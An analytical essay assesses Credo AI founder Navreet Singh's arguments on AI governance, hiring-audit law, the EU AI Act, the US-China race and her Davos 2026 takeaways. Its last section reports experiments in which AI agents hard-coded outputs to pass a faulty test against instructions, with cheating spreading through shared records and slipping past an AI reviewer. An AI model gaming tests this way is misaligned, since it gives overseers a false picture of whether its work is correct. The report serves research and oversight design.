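All this counts against Singh's trust in disclosure. She had told Congress that companies keep results private because they lack a benchmark, and that a duty to report would fix this. New York created such a duty, and most employers still published nothing. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers withhold results because a bad score helps anyone who sues, a motive Singh left out. The maximum penalty for not publishing, $1,500 a day, comes to $547,500 a year for a single violation, and a discrimination case can cost more. An employer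 with a poor result may therefore be better off breaking the disclosure law.

Columbia News Service reported in *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) that the law led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, even without enforcement. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, since no law makes employers publish the bias of their human recruiters.

A better law could still show that much of Singh's case is right. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to file audits with the regulator, which would publish them in one place. My only addition would be to give employers less say in whether the law covers them.

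### Does governance win customers?

Singh's main argument to business is that governance is a competitive advantage. She told Yee that companies that adopt it "just to check boxes" will lose, while those that use it to build trust will land customers faster and keep them longer. She told el Kaliouby that AI is like a Bugatti or a Ferrari, with governance as the brakes and the pit crew. The comparison works well because a driver who trusts the brakes can go faster. In 2023 she had called governance the insurance policy you wish you had when you are in an accident. The insurance comparison fits less well, since insurance pays out after a crash and governance is supposed to prevent one.

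Singh told Madrona that companies that banned generative AI had already lost, as had the careless ones that waited for an accident. She put her hopes in "clever" companies that adopt generative AI and govern it at the same time.

Companies tell Singh that governance is "not a priority for me right now" because no regulation requires it. She replies that the point of governing AI is to earn trust by being open with customers, not to comply with regulation. Other companies say that governance doesn't apply to them, and she tells them to look at what their employees already use. The second reply is stronger because a company can check what its employees use within a week.

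The first reply holds where customers can see the governance and would be harmed without it. A bank buying a fraud detector will ask how the supplier tested it, and a supplier with a good answer may win the contract. Singh told Madrona that Credo AI had worked with the Data & Trust Alliance, a business group, on questions that investors should ask AI companies. Investors who asked them would reward governance in a similar way.

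The argument is much weaker for the applicant ranker. The employer pays for the software, but the applicant bears the harm and usually never learns of it. Applied to this case, Singh's racing comparison would have the car hit a spectator while the driver finishes the race. An employer may still lose good candidates through a biased tool, but it won't easily notice because it never interviewed them.

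Credo AI's sales suggest that regulation matters more than Singh acknowledges. The company's best sectors in 2023 were financial services, insurance and human resources, and she said that human resources had joined them largely because of new regulations. She also reported growing interest from unregulated sectors but gave no figures.

Later in the Masters of Scale interview, Singh said that "voluntary commitments don't work". If governance reliably won customers, companies would keep their commitments out of self-interest. But she was speaking mainly of big technology companies, which may have less to fear from unhappy customers. Her claims that governance wins customers and that voluntary commitments fail could both be true if some companies profit from governance and others need a law. In that case, a company that says it will wait for regulation may be right about its own position, and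 her argument doesn't show why it should act sooner.

### Policy by trial and revision

Singh wants governments to make policy roughly the way engineers release software. Regulators would try an imperfect rule in a limited setting, see how companies apply it, and revise it. She called this "adaptive policymaking" and said she was testing it with state and local governments. She thinks the public holds policymakers to a much higher standard than technologists, who can ship a flawed version and fix it later.

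The proposal suits a technology that changes every few months, but it depends on regulators being able to tell whether a rule worked, so they need to plan how to measure that from the start. New York City delayed Local Law 144 twice and revised the rules before they took effect, yet nobody could measure the result because employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered them.

She also wants companies to tell policymakers which safeguards are realistic. Companies know things that regulators don't, but they have a stake in the answer. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying shaped Local Law 144's definition of a covered tool, which later let many employers avoid the law's requirements.

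### The forecast about the EU AI Act

Singh told Yee that she expected a "Brussels effect", in which other nations would end up complying with EU rules as they had with the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. She also expected similar frameworks to "show up across the world". In 2023 she had told Madrona to think of the AI Act as ten times the GDPR.

Singh's forecast was right about a few countries but too confident about the world. Among the governments that followed, South Korea has an AI law, in force since January 2026, that puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI, and Vietnam passed a law in December 2025 that sorts AI by risk. Canada did not follow, as its AI bill, one of the foreign efforts Singh mentioned to Madrona, died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Nor did Japan, which passed an AI law that year with no penalties for companies, or the United States, where President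 Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws.

She was also too optimistic about the EU's timetable. In March 2023 she expected the Act to take effect that year, with enforcement within the next two years. It entered into force in August 2024. Its bans applied from February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025, but the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were not due until 2 August 2026.

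In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those rules, mainly because the technical standards that companies need were late. Singh had told el Kaliouby that the standards would arrive by the end of 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed that the rules would apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers.

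Under that timetable, the European duties that matter most for software that ranks job applicants have not yet begun, so it is too early to know whether multinational employers will apply them everywhere. Even after they begin, the Act will be narrower than Singh suggested when she told Yee that no AI application could launch in the EU without meeting its guardrails. Most AI systems fall outside the high-risk category and face few duties or none.

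## Conference talks and Davos in 2025 and 2026

At the Axios AI+ DC Summit on 17 September 2025, Singh told the journalist Ina Fried that the United States would lose the AI race with China if its industry didn't adopt tougher safety standards. She was applying her argument that governance wins customers to a whole country.

### Does the United States need trust to beat China?

In Axios' *Credo AI CEO says U.S. needs safety standards to win AI race*, Singh argues that businesses and consumers must trust American AI before they will use it widely, and that they will trust it only if companies govern it. She concludes that a country that neglects governance will lose to China. If people discuss the best AI innovations without discussing governance and trust, she said, "we should really count ourselves out".

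Whether Singh is right depends on what counts as winning the AI race. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wants most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). By that definition she has a point, because a hospital in Brazil that distrusts American models can buy elsewhere. At the summit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, talked about keeping America's lead in chips. If the race is about who builds the most capable systems, customers' trust matters much less.

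The Brazilian hospital could lose some of its trust in American AI and still buy it if it trusts Chinese AI even less. Singh's conclusion about China depends on comparing buyers' trust in the two, but she didn't make that comparison in the remarks Axios published.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made the opposing case at the same event. He said the country must put beating China ahead of regulating AI safety, because the winning nation's values "will dominate AI", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). A week earlier he had introduced a bill to let AI companies seek temporary relief from regulations. He also still hoped for a moratorium on state AI laws, according to Axios' summary of the day (2025). His model was the early internet and Bill Clinton's "light touch", according to an attendee's account, FINN Partners' *Who's Shaping the AI Debate*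 (2025).

The internet is a good example for Cruz, since American companies came to dominate much of it under light rules. But regulation also supplied some of the trust that online shops needed. Since the 1970s, US law had capped a cardholder's losses from credit card fraud at $50, which made it much less risky to type a card number into an unfamiliar website. Cruz accepts rules where the harm is plain. He backed the Take It Down Act, which makes technology companies remove intimate images posted without consent.

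Singh and Cruz both cited the race with China on the same day, in support of opposite goals. Axios called the race an "all-purpose card" that people can play for almost any position on AI policy.

#### What the surveys show

Weak governance doesn't seem to keep most companies from adopting AI. ABI Research cites an Okta survey in which 91% of organisations already used AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Only 10% of respondents thought their organisation had a well-developed strategy for governing AI. An Intuit executive told the Axios summit that more than 90% of the small businesses his company had surveyed used AI in some capacity.

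The figures don't refute Singh, because "use" covers both a clerk who drafts emails with a chatbot and a bank that lets an AI agent approve loans. Distrust could keep companies from handing important decisions to AI even while nearly all of them use it for easy tasks. The figures also don't separate American AI from Chinese AI. And the companies behind them have a commercial interest in the subject. Okta sells software that controls who and what can get into a company's systems, and Intuit puts AI into its accounting products.

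The evidence for Singh's argument is no better. Julie Bell Lindsay told the summit that trust was one of the biggest obstacles to adopting AI, but she runs the Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors and sponsored the session. A fair test would be to offer similar foreign buyers the same American system alongside a Chinese rival at a known price, and to give only some of the buyers an independently checked safety report on the American system. Singh's argument holds only if noticeably more buyers choose the American system when they get the report.

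### Governance without regulation

Singh told Fried that stronger governance isn't the same as more regulation. She described governance as understanding risk and following a company's own policies and standards. The distinction is sound, because a company can carefully test a chatbot that no law covers, or obey every law without understanding what its chatbot might do. The distinction also let Singh ask for more safety work without asking the White House for new rules, although in 2023 she had asked the Senate for a federal regulator.

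But the distinction makes her argument about China harder to defend, because customers abroad can't see most of a company's internal policies. Suppose ten American companies sell diagnostic software and nine of them test it thoroughly. If hospitals can't tell which nine, a scandal at the tenth will hurt them all, and each of the nine has less reason to keep paying for tests. A country's reputation for safe AI therefore needs a common standard and someone outside the companies to check that they meet it.

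Singh was polite about President Trump's AI action plan, which the White House had released that July. *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China* (Steakin, 2025) describes 24 pages with more than 90 federal actions, aimed at American dominance through deregulation. Singh called the plan a good start and said that the industry needed to invest more in risk assessment. This is a milder complaint than saying the plan neglects risk, and the plan does call for more work on evaluating AI systems. She may have had a reason to be tactful, since Credo AI lists Dean Ball, who helped write the plan, among the speakers at its 2025 summit, held later that month.

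Her politeness is harder to reconcile with what she said about bias. According to FINN Partners, Singh told Fried that discussion of bias had been neglected under the pressure to build and adopt AI, and the two called for disclosure, spending on trust and safety, and evaluations fitted to each context. She had an obvious thing to criticise in the action plan, which called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. Credo AI's product draws on that framework.

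#### What Singh means by alignment

NYSE's *July 2025 Rewind* (2025) dates Singh's interview with Intercontinental Exchange to that July. In the interview, she explained how governance is supposed to create trust. The people responsible for an AI application first agree on its purpose and what to measure, then gather evidence from both the software and the business. People who understand AI have to oversee the process throughout. She described trust as "not a loose word" but a set of objectives, measures and evaluations.

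She called the task of reaching this agreement "the alignment problem", but AI researchers use the term for the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. A company can solve Singh's problem and still have the researchers' problem, because an AI agent may not do what everyone at the company agrees it should.

Singh also told Glinn that one of her goals was to "eradicate the word responsible", because responsibility should simply be part of how people build AI. She still wanted governments involved, and warned that AI would bring scarcity and misuse without a partnership between the public and private sectors. She said, without giving figures, that most of the builders she saw adopting AI tools were men, and that she would like more women as builders, founders, investors and board members.

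Other events left little record of her views. Webex's *Governance & AI* describes her Cisco AI Summit session with Dev Stahlkopf, chief legal officer of Cisco, which is a Credo AI customer. They discussed how to balance regulation with agility, but the description doesn't include her answer. HumanX gives only a title, "Governing AI Isn't Optional Anymore", and a short blurb for her session on 9 April 2026.

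### From a Forum article to Davos

Singh's connection with the World Economic Forum goes back to Credo AI's early days. In April 2021 she and Karen Silverman, founder of the advisory firm The Cantellus Group, wrote *AI governance's time has come* for the Forum's website (Silverman and Singh, 2021). The article answered six excuses for putting governance off: that nobody requires it, that it is too soon, that no one else does it, that it is someone else's job, that it costs too much and that nobody knows how. Their most useful reply, to the first excuse, was that laws on credit reporting, privacy and discrimination already applied to AI, so a company waiting for an AI law could already be breaking an older one.

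They answered the complaint about cost with examples of companies that governed too late. Microsoft, Amazon and IBM had withdrawn facial recognition from police use in response to public concern. According to the article, most companies couldn't survive pulling a product like that. That risk is a good reason to find problems before launch, but it also gives a small company a strong motive not to look for them afterwards.

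Singh (2026) returned to several of the same ideas in *Five Takeaways from Davos 2026*. Credo AI published it on its website on 23 January, the last day of the Forum's annual meeting.

| Subject | The 2021 article | Singh's account of Davos 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the AI | List the AI that the company uses, develops or plans | Find the AI that staff use without approval, and let them disclose it without punishment |
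| Accountability | Senior executives oversee AI, with advice from across the company | Every AI agent has a named human owner |
| Monitoring | Compare performance continuously with stated standards | Check agents while they run, keep a trail of their decisions, and add "circuit breakers" |
| Fit to the use | Start with a few important uses and assess their outcomes | Governments should fit their rules to the sector and the use |
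| National control | Absent | Countries want AI that they control and that reflects their own culture |
| Benefits | Governance can open new markets | People want to hear more about AI that has done measurable good |

The circuit breakers improve on the advice Singh gave on podcasts, which included no point at which a company would stop using a system. A circuit breaker at least lets a company interrupt one.

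Singh doesn't appear to have spoken on the Forum's official programme. Credo AI (2026) listed her panels and roundtables for the week, all at venues such as the HCL and Capgemini pavilions, India House, USA House and AI House, which companies, countries and other groups run around the official meeting. The company was advertising its founder's week in Davos, so it would probably have listed any official session.

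Her article is weak evidence of what leaders at Davos thought, because it describes conversations she took part in and ends by inviting readers to contact Credo AI about its platform. Her first two takeaways were about agents and shadow AI, which the company had already listed in its Davos invitation, along with the return on governance, as topics of its conversations that week. The World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers some outside support on agents, as it places the most serious operational risks after deployment, when systems adapt or interact with other models.

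#### Shadow AI

At AI House, Singh argued that employees turn to shadow AI because AI has become fast, cheap and powerful enough for individuals to act alone, not because they are careless. She recommended giving employees safe ways to disclose what they use, and called literacy "the unlock", since people can't follow policies they don't understand.

The advice on disclosure is good, because an employee who expects punishment will hide the tool. Literacy is a less convincing remedy. If people turn to unapproved tools because they are fast and cheap, as she says, many will understand the policy and ignore it. Giving them a decent approved tool would probably do more than a training course.

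Singh also applied the idea of shadow AI to children, for whom she wanted both education and "strong regulatory guardrails". Children talking to chatbots at home is a different problem, because there is no employer to approve their use. Her call for regulation came four months after she told Axios that governance didn't mean more regulation.

#### National control and rules for each use

Singh reported that "sovereign AI" was a dominant theme of the week. Governments wanted to depend less on others for computing, energy and infrastructure, and to have AI that fits local languages and values. Denise Wong, of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, told her that countries want to "preserve our way of life". Singh's practical advice was mostly about where to keep data. A national security system might run on computers cut off from outside networks, while a public health service needs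 secure flows of good data.

That covers only part of what these governments want. A ministry can run an American model on its own servers, keep all its data in the country, and still rely on an American company for the next version. This is also a problem for Singh's argument about China, because a government may trust American AI completely and still refuse to depend on it. Better governance wouldn't necessarily win the market share that Krishnan wants.

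On regulation, Singh criticised the "peanut butter approach" of spreading the same requirements over every use of AI. Healthcare and marketing carry different risks, but few regulators propose to treat them alike, and the EU AI Act already sorts uses by risk. It is harder to regulate a general model that a hospital and an advertiser both build on. Its maker can't know every use in advance, so some rules have to apply to the model itself. Singh's position allows for this, since she accepted common principles, such as transparency, alongside rules for each sector.

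Singh called for more success stories, provided they were genuine examples and not hype. She proposed measuring social benefits alongside risks. This would help because vendors will otherwise tell the stories that flatter them. A hospital that reports the patients an AI system diagnosed early should also report those the system missed.

### Who is accountable when agents work together?

Singh's most important point from Davos was that organisations are connecting AI agents faster than they can work out who is accountable for them. She said that trust breaks down when a company "can't explain, control, or own" what its agents do.

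A carmaker might use three agents to buy parts. The first shortlists suppliers and leaves one supplier's safety certificate blank, expecting a later check to fill it in. The second compares prices and assumes every shortlisted supplier has a certificate. The third orders from the cheapest supplier, and 5,000 uncertified brake parts arrive. The person in charge of each agent can show that it did its job, but the mistake happened in the handover between agents, which nobody was in charge of.

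Singh's recommendation to give every agent a human owner would not fix this, because the carmaker already has three such owners. It also needs one person responsible for the whole purchase. Her other proposals would help more, since a record of decisions would show where the certificate went missing and a circuit breaker could block any order without a certificate.

People in separate departments make the same kind of mistake, but agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other very quickly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was wrong, as if a test for addition expected 2 + 2 to equal 5. Agents were instructed not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete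 the task. An honest agent would fail the wrong test or report it, while a cheating agent would write code that returned 5 for that input.

When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also ran networks of 256 agents in which nothing was marked as accepted. There, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

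So the owner of a cheating agent may have given it the right instructions and seen good results when the agent was tested by itself. The shared record and the automatic check that accepted the first cheat are part of the cause, and neither belongs to any one agent. This supports Singh's worry about accountability and is another reason one owner per agent is not enough.

The experiments also bear on a popular remedy, using AI to supervise other AI. Singh discussed that idea on a 2025 episode of the podcast *The Neuron*, according to directory entries, along with a scale of governance maturity, industry-specific tests and trusted open-source AI. In one experiment, Vaid had an AI reviewer read every submission, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But catching a cheat wasn't enough when other agents could still read it. Of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked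 as rejected, 59 cheated anyway.

Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. When an agent warned its team about the faulty test before anyone had accepted a cheat, 20% of teammates cheated. When the same warning came after a cheat had been accepted, 82% did. This supports Singh's case for checking agents while they run, but the checks have to come before other agents build on the work.

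Companies may not see the same rates in their own systems, because about 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Results also varied greatly by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time, but Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Companies therefore can't rely on a model's good record elsewhere and need to test their agents together, on the work they will do.
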